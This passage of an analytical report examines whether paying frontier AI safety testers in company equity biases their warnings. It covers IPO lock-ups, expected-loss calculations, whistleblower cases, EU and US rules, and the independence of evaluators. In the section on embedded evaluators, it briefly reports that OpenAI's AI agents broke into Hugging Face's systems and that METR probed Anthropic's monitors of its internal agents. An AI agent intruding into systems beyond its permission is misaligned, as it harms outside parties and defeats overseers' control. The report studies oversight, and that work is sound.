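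None of the reported terms treats safety staff differently. Anthropic sets different limits on selling shares for founders and large shareholders than for other employees, but does not distinguish between people who build models and people who test them. Less is public about individual grants at OpenAI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that equity is a substantial share of pay at many leading AI companies, but they give no figures for any group of staff.

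Google and Meta pay their AI staff partly in the parent company's shares, which employees can sell on the stock market after vesting. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so blocking one AI model would probably affect their share prices less than Anthropic's. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Google owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic, so shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, also give employees a small indirect interest in a competitor.

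Some Anthropic shares now belong to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. Such funds hold 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A tester who donated her shares this way would no longer get richer when the price rose. But she might still care about the price because a higher one would mean more money for her chosen charity. If the charity worked on AI safety, she could persuade herself that a higher share price was good for safety.

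### When employees can sell

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including options and similar claims. By 3 December, its value excluding those claims had risen to about $1.63 trillion.

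OpenAI has not listed its shares. It is currently valued at $852 billion, according to Rai (2026) in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*. At the start of December, it was still trying to raise up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, and EconoTimes (2026), in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, expects it to list in the first half of 2027. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" and said the company needed more time to work on safety, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

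Anthropic's employees couldn't sell all their shares as soon as the company listed, because existing shareholders had agreed to a lock-up, a contract that restricts sales after a listing. The lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most shareholders and up to 365 days for the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5 per cent of the company, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Employees other than founders could sell 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes its annual results for 2026.

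After that, most employees will have to sell through a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require them to wait at least 30 days after making the plan before their first sale. Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

These plans make it hard for a tester who finds a dangerous flaw to sell her shares before anyone else hears about it. That is good for other investors, but she can't escape the financial effect of her own warning. The plans may also create a conflict over timing. If she has scheduled a large sale for March and finds the flaw in February, she has a reason to want the bad news to come out after the sale.

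Before the listing, Anthropic's employees depended on the company to organise share sales. In April 2026, current and former employees were among the shareholders who could sell at $25.91 a share, in an offer worth $4.66 billion in total. A tester who sold then to reduce her conflict of interest got less than a third of the November offer price. Few people would choose to sell early if they expected the company to keep growing.

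OpenAI's employees still can't sell their shares on a stock exchange. Sayidali and colleagues point out that AI companies gain leverage over their staff when they control the sales through which employees turn shares into cash. If OpenAI raised money at its target valuation, a stake now worth $5 million would be worth about $7.3 million, ignoring dilution from new shares. A tester with doubts about an important model would therefore have a reason to keep them to herself until investors had signed.

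### Who influences the decision, and what they own

A tester rarely decides whether to release a model. She reports her results, and the head of her team usually turns them into a recommendation. Senior executives generally make the final decision, though the board of directors can replace them if it disagrees strongly enough. At Anthropic, people higher up this chain often own far more equity than an ordinary tester is likely to have.

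The table values known holdings at $122.18 a share. The founders' figures are slightly too high because they include some options and stock units. The tester's holding is assumed.

| Person or group | Role at Anthropic | Equity | Loss if the price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tester | Tests models | $5 million (assumed) | $500,000 |
| Christopher Olah | Co-founder, leads research into how models work internally | $29.3 billion | $2.9 billion |
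| Dario Amodei | Co-founder, chief executive | $29.0 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Krishna Rao | Chief financial officer | $1.15 billion | $116 million |
| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | $1.15 million | $115,000 |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | Its share has no economic rights | $0 |

The other five founders, including Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, each own about as much as Olah or Amodei. A tester who warns against a release is therefore asking people to risk billions of dollars of their own money. It's hard to know how much the possible loss affects them, since someone with $29 billion can lose a tenth of it without changing how they live, while $500,000 might be the value of the tester's house.

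Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trust elects a majority of the board, but directors can own shares. One director, Reed Hastings, has stock units, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. Another, Christopher Liddell, bought shares at $83 the day after trading began, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*.

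The founders also control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, people with large equity holdings can overrule the one body that Anthropic designed to have no financial stake.

Less is known about OpenAI because an unlisted company doesn't have to publish its executives' holdings. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, though this may have changed since. A chief executive without shares can still have strong reasons to want a release, such as competition or the next funding round.

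### The expected cost of a warning

Three numbers determine how much a tester can expect to lose on her shares by giving a warning:

expected loss = value of her holding × fall in the share price if the company blocks the release × added chance of blocking

With a holding of $5 million, a fall of 10 per cent and an added chance of 0.5, this gives:

$5,000,000 × 10% × 0.5 = $250,000

The last number is how much her warning raises the chance that the company blocks the release. If that chance is 20 per cent without her warning and 70 per cent with it, the increase is 50 percentage points. She loses $500,000 if her warning tips the decision and nothing otherwise, so her expected loss is $250,000.

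The expected loss depends heavily on the assumptions. If the company only delays the model and its shares fall by 2 per cent, the expected loss is $50,000. If instead nine colleagues have already raised the same concern and her warning adds only 5 percentage points to the chance that the company blocks the model, it is $25,000. A tester at Google with $5 million of Alphabet shares would also face an expected loss of $25,000 if blocking a model cut Alphabet's value by 1 per cent and her warning added the original 50 percentage points.

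This calculation treats every warning as a false alarm. If the danger is real, releasing the model could hurt the company much more than blocking it, and the tester should subtract the loss that her warning prevents:

net expected loss = holding × added chance of blocking × (fall from blocking − chance of disaster × fall from disaster)

Suppose a disaster would halve the share price, and blocking the release would certainly prevent it. The tester still has $5 million of shares, and their warning still raises the chance of a block by 50 percentage points.

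| Chance of disaster if the company releases the model | Average fall that blocking prevents | Effect of warning on the tester's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Loses $250,000 |
| 5% | 2.5% | Loses $187,500 |
| 15% | 7.5% | Loses $62,500 |
| 20% | 10% | Breaks even |
| 40% | 20% | Gains $250,000 |

If the chance of disaster is above 20 per cent, her shares give her a reason to speak up, as supporters of equity pay would hope. Below 20 per cent, they give her a reason to keep quiet, even though most people would find a 15 per cent chance of disaster alarming. If the disaster would make the shares worthless, the break-even point falls to 10 per cent.

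As with the head of compliance's shares, harm to outsiders affects the tester's pay only as far as it lowers the share price. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of deleting its customers' files, which would drive them away and halve the company's value, the tester breaks even by warning about it. A second model might have the same chance of helping someone make a biological weapon, but investigators would probably never trace the weapon to the model, so the shares would fall by only 2 per cent. Warning about the second model would cost her $240,000, almost as much as a false alarm, although it could do far more harm than the first.

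Being able to sell shares makes this worse. A blocked release lowers the share price soon after her warning, while a disaster may take a year or more to appear. If she has sold 45 per cent of her shares by then, as Anthropic's first two sale windows allow, the disaster affects only the remaining 55 per cent. The break-even chance then rises from 20 per cent to about 36 per cent.

The formula also counts only the shares. A tester may care about her conscience, her reputation or the people a model could harm, and might well give up $250,000 for them. The loan officers in Cole and colleagues' study turned down applications even when every approval earned them money, though the sums they gave up were much smaller.

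### What happened to the share price after a real delay

The assumption that blocking a release would cut the share price by 10 per cent is a guess, and one recent event suggests otherwise. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November 2026, amid reports that the company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model. Amodei said pretraining would start in January instead of November to improve safety and security.

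MarketBeat's automatically generated report listed the delay as bad news, and an optimistic revenue estimate and Anthropic's addition to a major share index as good news. The shares might have risen even more without the delay. Investors may also have thought better security was worth a six-week delay, or they may not have cared. Delaying the training of a future model also costs less than blocking a finished one that customers are waiting for.

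Anthropic's share price has been so volatile that the effect of most warnings would be hard to detect. Between 25 November and 3 December it rose 65 per cent, from $73.85 to $122.18, and the employee with 41,000 options gained about $2 million. She couldn't have known afterwards how much of that gain came from any one decision, but she could still predict that investors would dislike losing the company's most important product.

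### Equity as pressure on people who leave

Equity can also discourage testers from speaking out after they leave. In 2024, OpenAI asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after media coverage.

This was a more direct threat than a falling share price. Kokotajlo risked losing all the equity he had already earned, whether or not his criticism affected the company's value. Under the earlier assumptions, warning about a release would cost a tester with $2 million of shares an expected $100,000, while refusing to sign could have cost Kokotajlo twenty times as much.

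In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. OpenAI's retreat removed the immediate threat to his equity, but Sayidali and colleagues argue that a company can still put similar pressure on employees as long as it controls their chances to sell their equity.

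Jacob Coxon gave up his whole equity grant when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months at the company. He left because he thought AI companies were racing recklessly towards systems they might not be able to control. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that employees had to stay for six months before any equity vested. The value of his grant is not public.

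Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This makes his warning more credible, because an employee who gives up money to say something probably believes it. But he still had a financial interest in the industry, because he owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. He criticised both companies, so he probably wasn't trying to help one at the other's expense.

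His case is only loosely related to safety testing. He had worked on pretraining at both companies, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what pressure to race would do in the future.

Some employees criticise their company without leaving first. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research into making AI systems behave as people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger's equity is not public, but as a senior employee he probably had some, and it didn't stop him from speaking.

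### Is there a case of a biased test result?

A tester's financial interest in a release does not prove that she biased any result. The cases of Kokotajlo and Coxon show that AI employees can lose a lot of money by leaving or speaking out, but neither case involved a tester who protected the value of her shares by changing a score, ending a search for a danger too early or approving a model.

Another dispute at OpenAI relates more directly to a release decision. The company dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Even if OpenAI did dismiss her for objecting, it would have punished a warning she gave, which is different from a checker withholding a warning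 because of her shares.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that equity has no effect, because a tester can lean towards the convenient answer without anyone noticing, even the tester. Repeat checks like those in Gujarat might reveal such a bias. People without equity in the company would have to redo a random sample of the testers' work, with the same access to the model and enough time to look properly.

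## Do any AI laws, standards or company policies limit testers' financial interest?

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree that risk staff should have incentives to judge danger without bias, but the relevant passage does not mention pay or shares. It still comes closer to insulating pay than the state laws of California, New York and Illinois do. Outside evaluators face stricter rules, which bar payment that depends on results and require them to disclose their financial ties.

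### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the danger that the most capable models will cause very large-scale harm. Independent experts drafted the Code as one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on risk staff. Meta has not signed, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the EU's AI Act (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). When the European Commission (2025) invited companies to sign, it said it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories kept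 to the Code.

Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* promise in Commitment 8 to define who is responsible for systemic risk, give those people enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture. Measure 8.3 lists seven example indicators of such a culture. The third is "setting incentives and affording sufficient independence" for staff who assess and reduce systemic risk, to discourage excessive risk-taking and "encourage an unbiased assessment".

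Kodama and Chen summarise this as a requirement, but the Code's wording is weaker. A signatory has to take "appropriate measures" to promote a balanced approach to risk, and good incentives are only one possible sign that it has done so. Others include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A company with good survey results could argue that its culture is healthy and leave its equity grants unchanged.

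An official could also make a case against those grants. The word "incentives" naturally covers pay, and the drafters wanted the Code interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The tester with $5 million of shares would lose an expected $250,000 if her warning proved a false alarm, so it would be odd to say that her company had set incentives for an unbiased assessment. But the official would be relying on an inference, whereas a bank supervisor can point to an explicit rule.

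The third indicator also combines restraining people who take risks with protecting the judgement of people who check them, two aims that banking regulators kept separate. A signatory could therefore defend shares that vest over four years as a restraint on reckless releases, even though the same shares can give a tester a reason to keep quiet.

The Code is more specific about how to divide responsibilities between jobs. Under Measure 8.1, a company can show that it has allocated responsibility properly by dividing it much as banks do with their three lines of defence. Heads of research or product own the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors how those risks are managed, and must not also run research or product development. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, gives the board assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

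This condition keeps the chief risk officer from judging her own products. But she could meet it while holding $100 million of the company's shares, because it covers only her responsibilities.

Signatories must also keep records of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk assessments, and give them on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Office could therefore ask a company how it sets its testers' incentives, though the Code doesn't require the company to publish the answer.

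### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 is binding, but none of the duties Kodama and Chen describe concerns how a company pays its testers. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, work with third parties and protect their models from theft.

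The protections against retaliation are the part most relevant to a tester's financial interest. Employees who assess or manage risk may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to investigate. A tester whose manager cancelled her unvested shares because she had made such a report would have good grounds for a complaint.

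The same law would not help her if the company listened to her and blocked the release, and its share price then fell, because she would have lost the money without anyone retaliating against her. It might also not protect her if her concern was less serious, for instance that a model had scored just under a threshold and needed two more weeks of testing. An employee can reasonably believe that a test was inadequate without having reason to believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger.

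The EU Code has a similar gap. Signatories promise not to retaliate "in any form", such as by dismissal, demotion or negative evaluation, against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Cancelling a share grant would presumably count too. But the promise covers reports to authorities, while most of a tester's warnings go to her own manager.

SB 53 could still help a company that wanted to insulate its testers' pay. According to Kodama and Chen, the commitments in a large developer's published framework are legally binding, and the state can fine the developer up to $1 million for each violation. If a company wrote in its framework that testers would receive no equity, it could not quietly drop the policy when recruiting became difficult. The law may also discourage companies from making that promise, since a company that pays its testers in shares without mentioning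 it does not risk a fine for doing so. The maximum fine is small for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and is only a fifth of the value of the assumed tester's shares.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen consider it quite similar to the California law. The differences they note, a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and more detailed frameworks, don't affect pay.

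In Illinois, large frontier developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the state's SB 315 (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). This requirement doesn't cover employees' pay. The word "retain" suggests that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the same arrangement, many auditors in Gujarat filed false reports. Auditors in Illinois may behave much better, but if developers choose and pay them, they will still have an incentive to report favorably, even though the law calls the audits independent.

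### Why outsiders face stricter rules

The EU Code's definition of an "independent external" evaluator is much stricter than anything it contains on employees. The evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and must reach conclusions free from the company's control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom.

No employee could meet this definition, because her salary comes from the company. The Code does not specify which parts of an employed tester's pay should depend on the company's success. Outside evaluators are also useful largely because other people can believe them, so a company gains little from hiring one whom nobody trusts. It may still learn something from an employed tester whom the public distrusts.

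Signatories must have independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. They are also exempt if they look early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and find none. In that case, they must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. A strict definition of independence could make this second exception more common, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

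The definition doesn't settle how much income from one client amounts to financial dependence. An evaluator that earns 80 per cent of its revenue from Google depends on it more than one that earns 5 per cent. In June 2026, the AI Office asked experts to help it develop requirements on independence and qualifications, and announced a workshop for July (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). The call concerned organisations outside the AI companies, so any resulting requirements would not determine what testers employed by those companies may own.

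These stricter rules also cover only part of the testing. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier AI companies, describes their practice in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Internal teams typically assess both a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and third parties can complement that work. A company could therefore use a strictly independent evaluator for one set of tests and still get most of its evidence from employees with large shareholdings.

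### What evaluators promise

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI models, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1. One of the forum's members, SecureBio, tests whether models have dangerous biological capabilities and whether their safeguards work. SecureBio helped write the standard and has explained how it applies each part.

To limit conflicts of interest, SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on the results of its work. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It discloses in every public report whether it received funding, and it also discloses other relevant conflicts. It doesn't let AI developers have financial or organisational control over its research. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but they can't have a result removed because it is unfavourable.

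This blocks the most obvious form of bias, a larger fee for a favourable report. It doesn't remove the wish to be hired again. Suppose an evaluator charges one company $400,000 per assessment and hopes to do three more for it. If a harsh report would cut the chance of winning each contract from 90 to 60 per cent, the evaluator can expect to lose:

3 × $400,000 × 0.3 = $360,000

The evaluator's fees don't depend on results, but an honest report would cost it more than a false alarm would cost the tester with $5 million of shares. The organisation bears the loss instead of one person, and an evaluator that only recovers its costs gives up no profit. Its staff may still worry about their jobs if several clients leave at once.

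*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts check AI companies' safety claims with access to confidential information. It recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships and that contracts include standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

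One way is to pool the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund paid into by frontier AI companies, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first capital. An evaluator paid by the fund would have less to fear from annoying one company. But all the money would still come from the industry, and an evaluator whose methods made every company look bad might receive less the following year. Pooling also achieves less if each company can still choose who tests its models, a choice the plants lost in the Gujarat experiment.

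Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. These reduce conflicts of interest that come from career hopes, but are less effective against those that come from equity. Suppose a tester leaves OpenAI with $2 million of vested shares, joins an audit firm, and has to wait two years before auditing OpenAI. By then her loyalty to the company may have faded, but she could still own the shares. To avoid the conflict, she would have to sell them, which is difficult while OpenAI is unlisted, or work on other companies' models. Even working on other companies' models might not be enough, because bad news about a competitor could raise the value of her OpenAI shares.

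The proposal would also extend audits beyond individual models to a company's governance, including how it makes decisions about safety. Auditors would see internal records and interview staff, so they could find out whether testers' bonuses or promotions depended on shipping models on time. An evaluator who only queries a model could not learn this.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded assessment gives an outside evaluator roughly the access of an employee, usually in the company's offices. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after the company's agents broke into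 the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies and evaluators agree beforehand on terms including access, security, legal protection and the evaluator's independence. Under their proposal, the evaluator would see as much as employees who do similar risk assessments, publish a detailed report at least quarterly and keep editorial control of it. Serious concerns that remained unresolved would go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

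This could allow a useful comparison between an employee with shares and an outsider without them, both assessing the same model with similar information. If the employee's conclusions were regularly more favourable, the company would have a reason to examine her incentives, although the two might also differ in skill or experience. The assessments so far have been too brief and narrow to support this comparison. At OpenAI, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

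Close contact also creates conflicts of interest, because an evaluator who spends months in a company's office will make friends there and may be offered a job. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods to protect the company's intellectual property. Such a clause could also protect the evaluator's judgement if it kept her from joining the company soon after assessing it.

The table sets out how far these laws, standards and proposals reach.

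| Text | Force | Employed testers | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to complying with a binding law | Incentives for unbiased assessment, no mention of shares | No financial dependence on the company |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Protection from retaliation, but no pay rule | Company must describe how it works with third parties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California |
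| Illinois' SB 315 | Binding | Audit duty doesn't concern their pay | Independent audit every year |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Voluntary | Outside its scope | No funding that depends on results, conflicts disclosed |
| Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | Auditors would review how the company makes safety decisions | Financial ties disclosed, cooling-off periods, new ways of paying |
| Charnock and colleagues | Proposal | Same access for outsiders as for employees | Independence terms agreed in advance |

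### The companies' own frameworks

Frontier AI companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks in documents usually called safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent.

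The twelve companies described little independent internal challenge. Seven scored zero for involving internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. On the latter, Anthropic scored 75 per cent for describing a similar position in detail, while Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each got 25 per cent for mentioning a related role. Stelling and colleagues graded governance under six headings: decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. Pay is not one of them, though it could come under risk culture.

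The scores measure written commitments, so a company may get no credit for a capable risk officer whom it doesn't mention. A company could also score well on a commitment that it carries out poorly, since the scoring did not test implementation.

Governance was also where the typical company was furthest behind the best practice of its peers. A company that adopted the strongest governance commitment found in any of the twelve frameworks would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can copy governance from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk don't exist yet. The same reasoning applies to pay, because a company can stop giving its testers shares without any new research, although it may need a lot of cash to pay them instead.

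The frameworks in use in September 2026 largely left outside testing to the companies' discretion. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promised to work with third parties "when available and feasible". The two chief executives' commitments to embedded evaluators go further. They would add evaluators with no financial stake in the company, but would not change existing testers' stakes.

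### Proposals for internal audit

Internal auditors could check whether testers' work was sound and report to the board instead of to the executives who want to release a model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), sets out four decisions for a company that wants internal audit: which risks to cover, whether to employ the auditors or hire an outside firm, how often to audit, and what information to let the auditors see. None of the four is about how to pay the auditors.

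Gomez and colleagues rely on the reporting line to the board to protect auditors' independence. They accept that in-house auditors may raise more doubts about independence than an outside firm would. But outsiders need access to secret information, which increases the risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues favour having an employed chief audit executive lead the work, with outside specialists supplying some of the expertise.

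An outside audit firm would usually receive a fee, while a full-time auditor at Anthropic or OpenAI would probably receive equity like her colleagues. In the mixed arrangement, the outside specialists might own no shares, but the chief audit executive would decide how to present their findings to the board. If she held $5 million of equity, she would have much the same financial interest in a release as the testers whose work she was auditing. A rule like the EU's for bank auditors would not stop her from owning those shares.

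## Should safety testers be paid without company equity?

Frontier AI companies should probably pay their safety testers in cash instead of equity, as long as their total pay stays about the same. Cash would remove one reason for testers to keep quiet about a danger. But testers would still fear losing their jobs, and executives, who own far more shares and make the final decision, would still have the same conflict of interest.

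### Scholl's argument

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, made the case for cash in a short 2024 essay, "Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity". He suspects that making advanced AI safe is a hard problem, but he thinks companies are failing even at the basics, and pay is his example. By risk evaluators, he means everyone at an AI company whose job includes sounding the alarm. His argument goes like this:

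1. These people get a substantial part of their pay in equity.
2. The equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing new models.
3. They therefore risk losing huge sums if they sound the alarm, which is an extreme conflict of interest.
4. Paying them in cash would remove this conflict.
5. So companies should pay them in cash.

The claim about pay is true at Anthropic and probably at most of its competitors. One commenter on the essay estimated that the big AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. It's harder to say who counts as a risk evaluator. Testers and a chief executive who decides whether to release a model both do, but Scholl's proposal is much easier to apply to testers.

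The claim about share prices is most likely to hold if a company stops releasing models altogether. Most warnings lead to smaller steps, whose financial cost is disputed. Anthropic lost government contracts when it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and it limited access to Mythos, its best model for finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it isn't clear that these choices reduced revenue, and Claude's app reached the top of the US app store charts after the dispute with the military. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks these and other safety decisions cost the company a lot.

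Fortune (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have claimed that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend. Even if they are right, their claim applies to research that improves a model. A tester who says that a finished model isn't ready is still asking the company to give up sales. If she owns shares, she has a conflict of interest as soon as she expects her finding to lower their price, even if it wouldn't.

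Scholl also assumes that a conflict this large can change what people report. An Anthropic employee with equity disagreed, at least about their own case. They had often argued inside the company for commercially costly decisions and could hardly remember thinking about their shares. They thought friends and colleagues distort people's views far more than equity does, and that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco matters about ten times as much as equity.

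Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Cole and colleagues' experiment with Indian loan officers supports that reply. Officers who earned more for approving loans also rated the same applicants as safer, although nobody paid them for the ratings. The employee may still be right that friends matter more, but a company can change how it pays its testers much more easily than it can change their friendships.

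Scholl overstates the case in writing that companies could avoid the conflict "simply" by paying cash. A tester who switched to cash would keep the shares she had already earned and might also own shares in other AI companies.

### Is a costly warning more credible?

One commenter, who had suggested a similar policy before Scholl did, gave what they considered the strongest objection to it. If a tester owns as much equity as her colleagues and warns against a release anyway, everyone can see that she is acting against her own interest. Her warning is a costly signal, a message that people believe because the sender gives something up to send it.

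The objection is right about warnings but doesn't cover cases where the tester gives no warning. Suppose a company tests 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous. A tester paid in cash catches most of the dangerous ones but also raises many false alarms, while a tester with equity waits until she is surer before raising an alarm. The figures in the first two rows of the table are invented, and the rest are derived from them.

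| | Paid in cash | Paid in equity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models she warns about | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Safe models she warns about | 180 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Chance that a warning is correct | 33% | 61% |
| Dangerous models she lets through | 10 | 30 |
| Chance that a model she passes is dangerous | 1.4% | 3.4% |

A tester with equity gives warnings that are nearly twice as credible, but she lets through three times as many dangerous models. If executives act only when they think a danger is more likely than not, they will ignore every warning from a tester paid in cash, so the company is better off with the tester who has equity. If they investigate every warning, cash is better, because a second round of tests can weed out false alarms, but nobody will recheck the 30 models that the tester with equity let through.

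The answer depends on whether testers fail to warn or companies ignore their warnings. The commenter called this a key question and added that equity would be a reasonable way to pay testers if they were all incorruptible altruists. Given what the commenter knew of AI companies, though, they still thought testers should ideally be paid in cash.

People outside the company may not see a shareholder's warning as a costly signal. Many believe that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, so they may take the warning for advertising. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic without any of its equity, but a professor at a Stanford event in November 2026 still asked whether his OpenAI shares undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that giving them up might help his case, called them "blood money", and said that he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money,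 Bro*.

The professor saw Coxon's shares as a stake in what Coxon was condemning. Under the theory of costly signals, the shares should have made Coxon more believable, because his warnings could reduce their value. But outsiders seem to trust someone with no shares more than someone who risks losing them.

A promise to give up money is also weaker evidence of someone's priorities than actually giving it up. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of surviving AI (Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*). He may well mean it, but writing this cost him little, so his colleagues can learn less from it than from a warning that lowered the share price.

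### Would colleagues still listen?

The same commenter thought that testers might have more influence if the company treated them as normal employees. Colleagues would then see them as part of the group and feel some loyalty to them, rather than suspect them of belonging to a rival camp of AI safety activists. A tester could tell an engineer that a delay would hurt them both but that she still thought it was necessary.

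How safety testers are paid matters because a company's staff can put pressure on its leaders. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin urges employees to object loudly from inside, and argues that AI companies give way partly because they fear losing people they need.

Another commenter replied that none of this should matter. In a sound process, the tester estimates the risk as objectively as she can, and the company then does what it decided in advance to do at that level of risk. If the decision depends on how loyal she seems or how much money she is losing, the company should fix its broken risk management first.

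The first commenter agreed but didn't expect AI companies to have a sound process, and pointed out that it is tricky to decide in advance what to do. That concern is fair. Credit Suisse's systems had detected the danger from Archegos, but its staff failed to act. Colleagues trust a tester mostly because they have worked with her for years, and she can still work alongside them if she is paid in cash, so a lack of equity should harm that trust less than it might seem. Some colleagues may resent that a delay costs them money but not her, while others may be relieved that she isn't thinking about her shares when she tells them a model is safe.

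### Does equity help testers care about disasters?

Another argument for equity is that testers with shares lose money if a released model does great harm. But as the earlier calculation showed, this makes warning the better financial choice for them only when a disaster is likely enough and would sharply lower the share price.

Equity adds even less to a tester's motivation to prevent the very worst disasters. If she believes that a model could kill everyone, including her, she will care whether or not she owns shares. Shares add the most motivation for less severe disasters that might ruin the company but not the tester's life, such as a model deleting customers' data.

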